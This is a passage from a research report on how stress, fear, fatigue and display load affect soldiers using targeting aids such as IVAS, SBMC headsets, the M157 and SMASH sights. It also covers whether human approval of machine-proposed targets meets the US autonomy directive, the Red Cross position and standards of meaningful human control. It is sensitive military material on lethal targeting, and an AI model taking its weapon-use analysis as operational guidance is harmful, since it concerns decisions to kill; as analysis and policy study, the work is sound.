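Fear can also make people shoot sooner. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012), officers facing an approaching attacker fired earlier when the threat was greater. The threat did not affect their judgments of his distance, so fear seems to have changed how close they were willing to let him come.

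Practice can reduce some of these effects. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, had 27 officers shoot at an opponent who sometimes shot back with soap cartridges. At first they all shot less accurately when he did. Those who then trained under this threat no longer lost accuracy. This result concerns aim, so it doesn't show that such training would stop an officer from shooting someone who has surrendered.

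Soldiers did not show the same bias in a larger experiment. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, tested 79 male US soldiers on a camouflage task much like the one in Gardony's checkpoint experiment. After each mistake, a belt around the soldier's torso gave him an electric shock in one session and only vibrated in the other.

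| Camouflage | Penalty for a mistake | Enemies shot | Friends shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Shock | 82% | 12% |
| Clear | Vibration | 64% | 11% |
| Unclear | Shock | 77% | 27% |
| Unclear | Vibration | 81% | 29% |

Unclear camouflage more than doubled the share of friends shot, while the threat of a shock hardly changed it. Soldiers shot more of the clearly marked enemies under threat of shock, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each soldier made only 15 decisions per session, spread over several levels of clarity, so his score for clearly marked enemies probably rests on two or three decisions.

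The shock made soldiers decide slightly earlier and with less confidence (3.3 rather than 3.8 on a five-point scale). Earlier, less confident decisions are a concern for supervision even if the error rate stays the same.

Cantelon and colleagues doubt that the shocks frightened the soldiers much. Heart rates were about six beats a minute higher with the shock, but anxiety ratings afterwards were almost the same in both sessions and within the range for little or no anxiety. Each soldier had chosen how strong a shock he would tolerate, and the researchers generally used one level lower. Infantrymen may not find a shock at that level very alarming.

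The penalties may also explain why the soldiers' results differed from those of the police. The belt punished a soldier equally for shooting a friend and for sparing an enemy, so he had no reason to favour shooting. The cannon imitated an armed suspect firing back, which gave the police a reason to shoot first. Combat is probably closer to the cannon, because the danger to the soldier comes from the enemy he spares. But earlier experiments with electric shocks found a bias towards shooting, so the penalties cannot fully explain the difference.

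Fear doesn't always make people shoot. A study of police cadets, also called *Shoot or Don't Shoot*, describes research on real confrontations which found that Norwegian officers tended to hold their fire until a threat had become an actual attack. Officers on a real street know that a mistake could kill someone, a consequence that no video experiment can reproduce.

### When waiting costs too much

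The same study of cadets describes an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground needed an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire. Officers who already had their guns aimed at the suspect needed 380 milliseconds to respond. An officer who waits for the gun to move is therefore likely to fire second, even if he has already decided to shoot when it does.

Combat stress pushes a frightened person to decide earlier, with less information. Kerick and Allender's participants made several times as many friendly-fire errors when targets appeared more briefly, even though no one was shooting at them. Nobody can check a box or a label in a few hundred milliseconds, so a targeting aid could help only by giving the soldier more time to look at the person before the gun moves.

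*Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 review of 15 eye-tracking studies, links correct decisions to looking at the right thing, usually the suspect's hands. In one study, among elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect, the share of looks directed at the object in his hand rose from 18 to 71 per cent as the encounter went on. A targeting aid's mark that covers the hands, or draws the eye to a label beside the head, could therefore do harm in the most critical seconds.

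The police findings may not apply at infantry distances. Most police shootings happen within five metres, where an officer can see a suspect's hands. A soldier may be unable to see the hands of a man 200 metres away, but may have longer to take cover and watch him.

### Memory under mock captivity

The most intense stress researchers have studied in soldiers comes from mock captivity at survival schools. For *Stress-Induced Deficits in Working Memory and Visuo-Constructive Abilities in Special Operations Soldiers* (2006), Morgan, Doran and colleagues randomly assigned 184 soldiers to take a drawing test before, during or after this training. The soldiers copied a complicated figure and later drew it from memory.

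Soldiers tested before or after the stress performed normally. Those tested during it remembered the figure worse and copied it piece by piece instead of as a whole. The copying result is more surprising because these soldiers had the figure in front of them. A soldier in that state might read each mark on a map correctly but fail to see that three of them surround his own squad.

A smaller experiment found similar effects. Taverniers, Van Ruysseveldt and colleagues (2010), in *High-intensity stress elicits robust cortisol increases, and impairs working memory*, randomly assigned 27 Belgian special forces candidates to a mock-prisoner exercise or a control group. The exercise raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol and worsened both memory for the drawing and the ability to repeat strings of digits. Repeating digits is similar to holding a grid reference in mind while answering the radio.

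Milder stress doesn't reliably have these effects. *Stress-induced HPA activation in virtual navigation and spatial attention performance* describes an experiment in which the stress of public speaking did not affect memory for the same drawing or for digits. A display that people can use comfortably when slightly nervous may therefore be too hard to use in a firefight.

### Loads, heat and hunger

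Carrying a heavy load seems to slow soldiers down more reliably than it reduces their accuracy. A review of backpack studies, *Impact of Backpacks on Ergonomics*, reports lower shooting accuracy after 45 minutes of carrying 40 per cent of body weight, as well as slower decisions and weaker short-term and working memory. Another review, *The impact of body armor on physical performance of law enforcement personnel*, reports reduced rifle accuracy after a 20-kilometre march with up to 61 kilograms. It also describes soldiers who, after repeatedly lifting boxes in combat gear, took longer to engage targets but were no less accurate.

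At very short range, exertion may hardly affect shooting. *Factors Influencing Marksmanship in Police Officers* found that scores changed little after exercise when officers fired from less than ten metres. In a study at 15 metres, the shots spread further apart but still hit the target. The same spread would matter far more at 200 metres, where a sight that corrects the aim or times the shot might recover some of the lost accuracy. The sight could do less about the slower thinking, and its weight adds to the load.

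Moderate heat tends to leave simple reactions intact while weakening working memory and the ability to hold back a response. Hard work, dehydration and protective clothing worsen these effects. A hot soldier could therefore press a button in response to an alert as fast as usual, but find it harder to keep from pulling the trigger. The US Army textbook chapter *Psychological Aspects of Military Performance in Hot Environments* notes that the effects also depend on skill, mood, motivation and whether the setting is combat, training or a laboratory.

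The findings on hunger are inconsistent. *Energy Deficiency in Soldiers* reports that vigilance, memory and shooting got worse after some long field exercises, but that shooting skill did not decline after four days of severe underfeeding. In laboratories, two days of underfeeding impaired thinking during exercise but not at rest. In field exercises, lost sleep seems to be a larger problem than hunger. But *Understanding stressors in combination* notes that hunger can make it harder to switch between tasks and hold back responses, and a soldier with several alerts and a rifle needs to do both.

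### Cue narrowing

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal shrinks the range of cues a person uses, such as a footstep or an open window. People stop using irrelevant cues first, so a little arousal can improve performance. With more arousal, they miss relevant cues too, and tasks that depend on many of them suffer soonest. In its 1997 report on soldiers' displays, the National Research Council applied this idea, called cue narrowing, to stress.

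A soldier can hit one visible gunman using few cues, but identifying the people in a street takes many, including clothing, hands, the behaviour of bystanders and a radio message from a minute earlier. If Easterbrook was right that emotional arousal narrows the range of cues people use, a frightened soldier could shoot well while becoming much worse at identifying people.

A mark from a machine could help a frightened soldier or take up what little attention he has left. In a simple example, a gunman could be in any of eight places on a street. A calm soldier has time to check all eight, while a frightened one checks three at random. If a sight marks two of the places, the frightened soldier checks those first and can check only one of the other six. The table gives each soldier's chance of finding the gunman.

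| | Calm soldier | Frightened soldier |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 100% | 38% |
| Gunman at a marked place | 100% | 100% |
| Gunman at an unmarked place | 100% | 17% |

If the gunman is at a marked place 80 per cent of the time, the marks raise the frightened soldier's overall chance of finding him from 38 to 83 per cent. They help on average as long as they are more accurate than random guessing. But when the gunman is somewhere unmarked, they cut the frightened soldier's chance of finding him by more than half. The marks make no difference to the calm soldier, so an experiment with relaxed participants could miss both the benefit and the harm.

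A trained soldier looks first at the places he would use himself rather than searching at random, so he would do better than 38 per cent without the marks and gain less from them. An enemy who has learned which places the software misses would make matters worse.

It is less certain that stress narrows a soldier's attention in this way. In one of Koedijk's virtual rooms, only about four in ten soldiers checked a blind spot before going to the armed man they had just shot, which looks like fixation on a known threat. In another room, more than eight in ten checked a blind spot first, so the layout of the room may have mattered more than the stress.

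*The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* (2025) tested whether officers running a robot reconnaissance mission would remember to do something later. Stress seemed to focus their attention, particularly if they had had military stress training, although the researchers had expected it to make them forget. Cue narrowing could produce the same result if the officers stopped noticing only unimportant cues, so the finding is encouraging about performance on the mission but provides little evidence about how they would respond to unexpected threats.

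The police officers facing the cannon looked where they normally looked but acted more on expectation, which suggests a different danger. A mark labeled "threat" creates an expectation, and a frightened soldier might follow it even while looking straight at a man with empty hands. Showing him the rest of the street would not help, because he would already be looking at the evidence. A plain box that doesn't identify the man as friend or enemy therefore seems safer, though nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of mark under threat.

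### From separate experiments to a firefight

No ethical experiment can make soldiers believe they are about to die, and even realistic simulations produce fairly modest stress. In a pilot study for Koedijk's test, special forces operators rated their stress at 35 out of 100 and marines at 39. The operators' ratings did not differ significantly from those in live training with aggressive actors and paint ammunition, so replacing the headset simulation with live training would not solve the problem.

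Collecting data from people under stress is also hard. Equipment faults left Cantelon and colleagues with heart-rate data from only 52 of their 79 soldiers. During Hell Week, Tharion and colleagues tested the trainees' alertness with monitors that recorded responses to tones, but fewer than half of the monitors still worked after three and a half hours, probably because they had been under water. The eye-movement test in *Oculometric Function More Strongly Predicts Working Memory than Stress in Military Officers* is promising because it tracked differences in working memory between officers. But it compared officers with each other in ordinary conditions, whereas an aid would need to detect a drop in one soldier's capacity.

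Predicting who will cope is also hard. *Psychological, physical, and cognitive factors that influence tactical performance* (2025) looked for traits associated with good performance in 25 male soldiers under threat of shock. Fitness, conscientiousness and some ways of coping were linked to recognising objects correctly. With so few soldiers and measures from 13 areas, some of these links probably arose by chance, so an army shouldn't use them to decide who gets the display.

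Some conclusions can still carry over to combat. A soldier who has hardly slept for three days will almost certainly miss things while keeping watch. Danger might wake him up for a few minutes, but he will see no danger for most of a night on guard. Intense fear probably also weakens the memory he needs for maps and messages, since two experiments found this in selected, highly trained men.

The effects of different stressors cannot simply be added together, because the effect of one can depend on another. Underfeeding, for example, harmed thinking only during exercise. Fear might partly offset sleepiness, or it might use up what remains of a tired soldier's working memory. Field exercises that combine these stressors can show the total impairment but not which stressor caused it. That matters because an aid designed for sleepy soldiers may be wrong for frightened ones.

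The largest gap in these experiments is that none gave stressed soldiers both a targeting aid and several streams of alerts. Scribner's infantrymen did arithmetic while shooting but were in no danger, and in the 2015 hand-off trial the enemy shot accurately but could hit only simulated soldiers.

Researchers could easily close part of this gap by combining Gardony's checkpoint, which already has the boxes and the windows to watch, with the shock belt from Cantelon's version. They could run the test at night after participants have had two days of little sleep, and occasionally put a gunman where no box appears. To imitate a firefight, they should deliver the shock more often after a missed enemy than after a friend is shot by mistake.

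## What army field tests of the complete systems found

The US Army has sent whole infantry companies into the field for days with complete targeting aids, which is more realistic than any of the laboratory experiments. When it tested one of these aids, a headset called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), soldiers preferred their existing equipment and shot better with it. But the Army was deciding whether to buy IVAS, so it looked mainly for faults in the equipment, and it has published no measure of how much attention the headset required.

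### One headset in place of several devices

IVAS was a customised Microsoft HoloLens. It combined a see-through display, thermal and low-light cameras, a compass, and software for maps and messages, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. A wireless link brought in the picture from the rifle's thermal sight, and a radio let all the IVAS wearers in a company exchange data. Each soldier also carried a small computer and three batteries. The Army meant to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with the system.

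The soldiers' existing equipment already did much of this with separate devices. They had Nett Warrior, a chest-worn phone with maps, and either single-eye or binocular night-vision goggles. The maker of one binocular model says it includes augmented reality (Terrill, 2026, *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech*). The tests therefore mostly compared one display with several, rather than soldiers who had digital information with soldiers who had none.

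### The 2022 demonstration

In May and June 2022, an infantry company at Fort Bragg carried out three 72-hour missions, two with IVAS and one with its current equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges, where they shot individually from fixed positions and manoeuvred in pairs and as squads. They used each range by day and night, with both sets of equipment.

The company accomplished its missions more successfully with its current equipment than with IVAS. On the range for pairs, or "buddy teams", soldiers hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. DOT&E's public summary gives no hit rates or times, so readers cannot tell from it how large these differences were. It also gives no comparison for the other two ranges. The Army restricted the release of the full 79-page report, according to Stars and Stripes (2022).

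The missions are weaker evidence than the shooting because the company did only one mission with its current equipment. Better weather or an easier enemy during that mission could have made any equipment look good. The soldiers also knew their current equipment much better than the new equipment, and Task & Purpose suggested that the learning curve might explain some of the poor performance.

Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, dizziness, headache, eyestrain or neck strain. More than 80 per cent of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in under three hours, on missions that lasted three days. DOT&E also lists "tunnel vision", which probably means a narrowed view rather than attentional tunnelling, since the soldiers separately complained of limited peripheral vision.

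Soldiers' other reasons for disliking IVAS included poor performance in low light, poor display quality, bulk, unreliability, difficulty shooting and an inability to tell friend from foe. DOT&E did not list too much information among them.

The complaint about telling friend from foe matters most for human supervision. DOT&E doesn't explain the cause or say whether anyone fired at friendly troops. A poor picture alone could cause the problem, since soldiers in the checkpoint experiments made many more mistakes when camouflage was unclear, even when their display worked properly. A soldier busy with a map might also have failed to look closely or trusted an outdated position on it.

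Microsoft had already tried to improve the display before a test in March 2022. The improvement varied from headset to headset, and soldiers were no more satisfied with the sensors or with their ability to detect and recognise the enemy. DOT&E had also asked for better low-light sensors and a wider view, but saw no improvement in either at the demonstration.

### What soldiers' ratings can show

The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022), released two months before the demonstration, found that the Army surveyed soldiers after IVAS tests but never set a minimum level of user acceptance. The auditors warned that the Army could spend up to $21.88 billion on a headset that soldiers might not want to use.

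The Army's acquisition chief objected that fatigue, weather and familiarity with old equipment all affect such ratings, and that soldiers had at first disliked night-vision goggles and machine guns. This is a reasonable objection to relying on ratings alone, but it doesn't account for the later results on the buddy-team range, because those were measurements of hits and engagement times rather than opinions.

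The auditors reviewed 56 survey questions on communications, lethality, mobility, protection, situational awareness and survivability. Both the questions and the answers are blacked out in the public version of the audit, so it is unclear whether the surveys asked about mental workload.

### The end of IVAS and the start of its successor

Soldiers from the 10th Mountain Division tried the Army's redesigned headset, IVAS 1.2, in January 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *Army completes squad-level assessment with latest IVAS design* (2024). In fiscal 2024, DOT&E observed this version only at internal Army events, not in operational tests. According to DOT&E's later *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the Army cancelled an operational assessment planned for April 2025, let the defence company Anduril take over Microsoft's contract, and decided not to test, produce or field any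 version of IVAS.

The cancelled assessment could have helped show whether overload made soldiers shoot worse. If they had still shot worse with a headset that fitted better and gave a clearer picture, the amount of information it displayed would have become a more likely cause.

The replacement is Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), for which three companies are building competing prototypes. They are Anduril, which has a $159 million contract (Defence Industry Europe, *Anduril secures $159 million contract*), the startup Rivet, and Twenty-Six Defense, formerly the American arm of Elbit Systems. A platoon leader wore a surrogate for the new system at an exercise in August 2025. The photograph *Soldier Borne Mission Command Surrogate System C1M1 2025* (Montanaro, 2025) shows him coordinating squad leaders by radio while using the display. A test of overload should examine that combination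 of tasks, but the Army has published no results from the exercise.

Anduril's EagleEye family of headsets is meant to reduce the mental demands on soldiers and the weight they carry, according to Army Technology. Around the start of August 2026, Army Rangers tried the company's first version for the Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC) programme, a pair of glasses with a separate bar of night sensors. Quay Barnett, who runs the programme at Anduril, told DefenseScoop that the design was not right for night use (*Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program*, 2026). Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to release the Rangers' comments.

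The next version will have a digital night display with a field of view about 70 per cent wider than that of current night-vision systems. This might fix one of the main complaints about IVAS. The display will also show all the daytime overlays at night. Barnett says a short button press will show brief information, a longer press will show more detail, and soldiers can clear the display quickly. Tests should begin in late January or early February 2027, and the Army could choose a design in fiscal 2028.

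Twenty-Six Defense says its new Primex headset lets soldiers "maintain awareness without distraction or cognitive overload". One of its directors also promotes the company's SBMC technology as a way to see behind a house by watching a drone's video. Terrill reports both claims but no test of either. The drone may well spare a soldier a dangerous walk around the house, but it also gives him another video to monitor.

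Rivet has delivered the first 70 prototypes of its smart glasses. Its chief executive, Dave Marra, wants a soldier to command an AI agent that would command robots and drones (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). The soldier would still have to check what the agent had told the machines to do. No independent results for any SBMC design appear to be public.

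### The M157 shoots well but handles badly

The M157 rifle sight gives a soldier much less to look at than a headset does, but soldiers in an October 2023 demonstration still rated its usability as "below average/failing", according to DOT&E. The new rifle with the sight attached had a low probability of completing one 72-hour mission without a critical failure, though DOT&E doesn't separate the rifle's faults from the sight's.

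A further assessment in October 2024 was more encouraging. Soldiers consistently qualified with the new weapons and showed that they could engage targets at extended distances, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints about the sight's ergonomics persisted despite these results, so bad ratings of a sight don't prove that soldiers shoot badly with it.

The shooting results are for the whole weapon, including a new rifle and new ammunition, so they don't show how much the sight contributed. DOT&E publishes no hit rates. Soldiers on a qualification range also don't normally have to work out whether a target is a civilian.

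One fault could cause misses even when the soldier is not mentally overloaded. Most of the M250 automatic rifles fitted with the M157 sight lost their zero, the alignment between the sight's aiming mark and where rounds land, during the assessment or a parachute test. A rifle that has lost its zero can miss even if the sight calculates the bullet's drop correctly. DOT&E stopped overseeing operational tests of the sight in July 2025, so it may not report on whether the Army fixes this.

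### Twelve soldiers in the woods

*A Comparison of Soldier Performance Using Current Land Navigation Equipment* (Glumm, Marshak and colleagues, 1998) measured workload and awareness much more carefully, with a far simpler display. In this Army field study, 12 infantrymen each walked two three-kilometre routes through dense woods. They navigated one route with a paper map, protractor, compass and hand-held satellite receiver, and the other with a small screen in front of one eye that combined the map with their position and heading. The researchers varied the order of routes and equipment, and the soldiers carried the same computer in their backpacks both times.

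With the helmet display, soldiers walked 1.8 times the straight-line distance on average, compared with 2.26 times with the ordinary equipment. They were no faster, apparently because they stopped whenever they looked at the display. They also rated their workload lower, both overall and for mental demand. Both differences are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts a change in only one direction. A two-sided test would give p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06.

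The lower workload may have come mostly from automatic updates rather than from wearing the display on the head. When a unit moved, soldiers with paper maps had to plot its new position, which took three and a half minutes on average. The helmet display updated itself, and the soldier only had to press a button. A phone could have saved him the same work. Glumm and colleagues leave open whether the benefits came from combining the information, showing it on the helmet, or both.

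The helmet display did not make the soldiers measurably more aware of their surroundings. They found an average of 7.3 objects along the route with the display and 6.3 without it, out of either 15 or 20 (the paper gives both totals). Their answers to questions about the positions of units and landmarks gave an average d′ of 1.0 with the display and 0.74 without. For someone with no bias towards "yes" or "no", those scores correspond to about 69 and 64 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Neither difference was statistically significant.

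Soldiers with either set of equipment sometimes stopped to read a device without noticing an object a few metres away. One man using the ordinary equipment, which had no head-mounted display, stood on a mine placed for the test and noticed it only when he stepped off.

Many of the soldiers hardly used the helmet display. Sensors recorded its position properly for eight of them on the test routes, and five of those eight kept it flipped up more than three-quarters of the time. A soldier who depended on IVAS to see in the dark could not put it away as easily. The 1998 display also carried few messages, and the soldiers did not have to shoot, so the study does not rule out that a headset showing more information could overload soldiers in combat.

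### Telling overload from a bad headset

Overload could explain why soldiers shot worse with IVAS, but several simpler problems could too. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations. Based on the soldiers' complaints, poor image quality and physical discomfort seem at least as likely as overload. The table lists a comparison that would help test each explanation.

| Possible cause | How it could lower hits or slow soldiers | Useful comparison |
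|---|---|---|
| Weight and fit | The soldier is slower to turn his head or settle behind the rifle | Current equipment with and without matching added weight |
| Poor picture or narrow view | He sees the target late or can't tell who it is | Current goggles against the headset showing only its night-vision picture |
| Nausea and eyestrain | He looks away, rests his eyes or moves less | The first minutes of wear against the third hour, with symptoms recorded |
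| Equipment failure | He loses the picture or has to restart the system | Runs with and without a recorded fault |
| Unfamiliarity | He hunts for the right control | The same course before and after weeks of practice |
| Too much information | He looks at the wrong thing or decides late | The same headset with few messages and with many |

The last comparison is the most useful for studying overload, especially if soldiers also do it with their current equipment. Suppose they hit 60 per cent of targets with that equipment when messages are rare and 55 per cent when messages are frequent. If they hit 45 and 40 per cent with the headset, they would do 15 percentage points worse with it in both conditions, which would suggest that its weight or picture was the problem. If they hit 58 and 35 per cent, the gap would grow from 2 points to 20 as messages became more frequent, as would be expected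 from overload. Patton and Rubinstein's planned comparison of spaced and overlapping events uses much the same logic.

Nausea could complicate this result, because a soldier who feels sick may have less attention for messages. The Army should run the comparison soon after soldiers put the headset on, before most symptoms appear, and repeat it later.

Counting only hits would still leave out important results. Eye tracking could show whether a soldier was slow to find targets or slow to identify them. The range should include friendly and civilian figures, with the shots at each counted, and occasionally an unexpected threat that no display marks. Workload ratings, a small secondary task and questions about where other soldiers were would help show how much attention the soldier had left.

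The Army may already have part of the answer for IVAS, since soldiers used all three ranges by day and by night. If the headset reduced their hits far more at night than by day, that would point to its low-light cameras. For SBMC, the main comparison would be fairly easy to run because Anduril provides a control for clearing the display. The same soldiers could shoot the same course with the display full and with it cleared, wearing the same weight on their heads.

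## When a soldier's approval counts as a decision

A soldier using SMASH still pulls the trigger, and its maker says the decision to fire remains his. But a person can pull a trigger simply because a box appeared. Governments, the Red Cross and several scholars have tried to define how much human involvement is enough. The official definitions mostly concern who chooses the target, and are less useful for judging whether that person had a sound basis for the choice.

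### The American directive

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

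A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, and control the "timing of when to fire", provided that the operator decides which targets to engage. SMASH fits this description closely, since the computer releases the shot only at a target the soldier has locked. The M157 and ARCAS leave even more to the soldier. The directive doesn't apply to unguided munitions, which include ordinary rifle bullets, so a lawyer might argue that it doesn't cover a sight that only corrects the aim.

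Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this review, but they still need realistic testing, and their controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The requirement for clear controls is hard to meet for a sight whose trigger fires at once in one mode and after a delay in another.

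Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) urges the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit waivers, which the directive allows for urgent military need. Those changes would hardly affect a sight like SMASH, because it needs no senior review.

Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive doesn't define. In 2016, US diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the setting, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the policy does not require a human "in the loop" for every shot, although many people assume it does. A soldier's choice of target makes a sight semi-autonomous, but US policy does not require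 that choice for every weapon.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on September 3, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording is still the best guide.

Senator Ruben Gallego worried that the update would weaken the rules. In a letter to the defence secretary, he asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards risk "friendly fire and civilian harm".

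That month, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would put much of the existing policy into statute and require a way for operators to intervene and take manual control, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft relies on DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Liang called the draft's prospects in the full Congress uncertain.

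### The Red Cross and meaningful human control

In its May 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. The weapon responds to anything its sensors match to a general profile, so its user doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where it will strike. The Red Cross wants governments to ban such weapons if they target people or have unpredictable effects. It would allow others only if their targets, area, duration and setting are limited and people can supervise them and switch them off.

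SMASH seems to fall outside the Red Cross definition, even though it fires in response to what its sensor detects, because the soldier has chosen this particular man, can see where he is and expects the shot at any moment. A sight that fired at any human shape crossing the crosshair while the soldier held the trigger would meet the definition, and the Red Cross would ban that use.

Many supporters of new rules prefer to ask whether people have "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) proposed three components of such control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful; and the army has designed and tested the weapon, and trained its users, well enough for them to control it. A soldier who locks onto whatever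 the software has boxed would not meet this standard, even though another soldier with the same sight could meet it by identifying a man before locking onto him.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two more abstract conditions. "Tracking" means that the system responds to its users' relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" means that responsibility for an outcome leads back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for its effects. SMASH's known release rule depends on whether the rifle will hit, not on whether the target has surrendered, so the sight satisfies tracking only in combination with a soldier who notices the surrender and lets go of the trigger. Tracing requires that soldier, or someone else in the chain, to understand that the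 sight won't detect a surrender.

The table applies these standards to three arrangements.

| Arrangement | US directive | Red Cross | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier locks a target and the sight times the shot | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Likely if he has identified the target and keeps watching |
| One operator selects a target and software assigns a shooter | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Depends on what the people approving it know |
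| Software engages anyone who fits rules set for an area | Autonomous | Autonomous, and banned against people | Doubtful, since nobody has judged the person attacked |

Rafael has said that Fire Weaver can work in either of the last two ways. Under the directive, a general class of targets is not a "specific target group", so an officer who approved attacks on any armed man in a neighbourhood would not have selected the targets. A system with such a mode would normally need senior review in the United States, even if most units never switched that mode on.

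### What the Geneva agreement leaves open

Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The talks are held under a weapons convention that works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

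Governments still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. For rifle sights, the definition may matter more than whether the accord is binding. If the drafters define autonomy by who selects the target, as the Pentagon does, even a strict treaty could fail to cover SMASH. If they instead require meaningful control over each attack, armies might have to show that soldiers can really refuse a machine's proposals.

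### What a soldier needs in order to refuse

Approval can prevent a mistake only if the soldier would sometimes refuse. To refuse, the soldier needs information the machine did not supply, time to use it and a workable way to say no. None of the standards is worded quite this way, but an informed, conscious decision requires information and presumably time, and the directive requires clear procedures for deactivating system functions.

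Independent information helps for the same reason that a second detector does. In the hypothetical market, if a soldier looked for himself, was as accurate as the software and made mistakes unrelated to its errors, the share of correct flags would rise from 15 to 77 per cent. If he simply accepted each flag, it would stay at 15. Even 77 per cent is far too low to justify shooting on those two judgements alone.

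An army can't tell from the approval rate alone whether soldiers are really deciding, because a rate of 98 per cent could mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is checking. Trainers could find out by planting wrong proposals among the right ones. If soldiers approved 98 per cent of the right proposals and 90 per cent of the wrong ones, their d′, a measure of how well they tell the two apart, would be only about 0.8. If they approved both equally often, d′ would be zero and their approval would be a formality. No army appears to have published such a test for a networked rifle sight.

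### A locked target and a held trigger

A soldier with a SMASH lock can usually see the target for himself through the sight. He may see a man's hands clearly at 50 metres, but at 300 metres, through the unmagnified SMASH 3000, he may know little more than that the software has drawn a box around a person. He can take as long as the fight allows before he pulls the trigger. His decision to start the shot can therefore be as real as it would be with an ordinary rifle.

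Holding the trigger is harder to regard as a continuing decision, because the soldier has to notice a reason to let go while steering the crosshair, and then needs time to react. If letting go takes about the 380 milliseconds that police officers needed to respond to a suspect, he can't save a man who raises his hands 250 milliseconds before the rifle lines up.

In the last instant before a shot, a SMASH user can't react fast enough to stop it, and neither can a shooter with an ordinary rifle. But earlier in the delay between the trigger pull and the shot, the SMASH user can still stop it by releasing the trigger. Training could help soldiers do this if it included targets that surrender after the trigger pull and if instructors scored soldiers on releasing the trigger.

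### A target assigned over the network

According to one of Rafael's accounts, a sensor operator, a weapon operator and a battalion command post all have to agree before Fire Weaver's user fires. If the weapon operator and the command post each independently noticed half of the sensor operator's wrong targets, a quarter would get through. If the command post always agreed, half would get through. If the weapon operator always agreed as well, all would, and the three approvals would stop no more mistakes than the sensor operator's approval alone.

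The directive requires "an operator" to select the target, but that operator need not be the person who fires. Artillery crews have long relied on observers to direct their fire at places the crews cannot see. This arrangement requires the observer to make a real decision, and everyone else should know that the shot depends on it. CSIS proposes treating the whole software-linked chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. A review of the whole chain could examine how the approvals work together as well as whether each device has an operator.

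The target can also change between selection and attack. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent after a formation of tanks that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the original approval covers each tank the drones find. A soldier assigned "the man at the window" has the same problem if a different man is now standing there.

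A soldier's refusal has to stop more than his own weapon. Suppose a rifleman declines a target because he can see a child beside it. If the software then assigns the target to a missile crew that can't see the child, his refusal hasn't protected the child. His reason needs to reach the next shooter, or the system should stop the engagement until someone has considered his reason. In its public descriptions, Rafael doesn't explain what happens after a refusal or make clear whether anyone could explain one in the advertised five seconds.

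### A mark from an unseen sensor

Suppose a sensor elsewhere produces a red symbol that appears over a closed door. The soldier can't see what the sensor detected and has no information of his own, so if he fires through the door, he is only carrying out someone else's judgement, or a machine's.

He could use the symbol as a reason to take cover, watch the door and ask who marked it. This gives him a better chance to make a real decision than a five-second request to fire, because he doesn't have to answer immediately and can refuse by doing nothing. But doing nothing is still hard. If a gunman comes out and kills a comrade, everyone will know that the display had shown a warning, whereas if he shoots a resident, he can use the same warning to defend himself. Soldiers will learn to fire if they expect to be held responsible only for the warnings they ignore.

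### Speed, volume and habit

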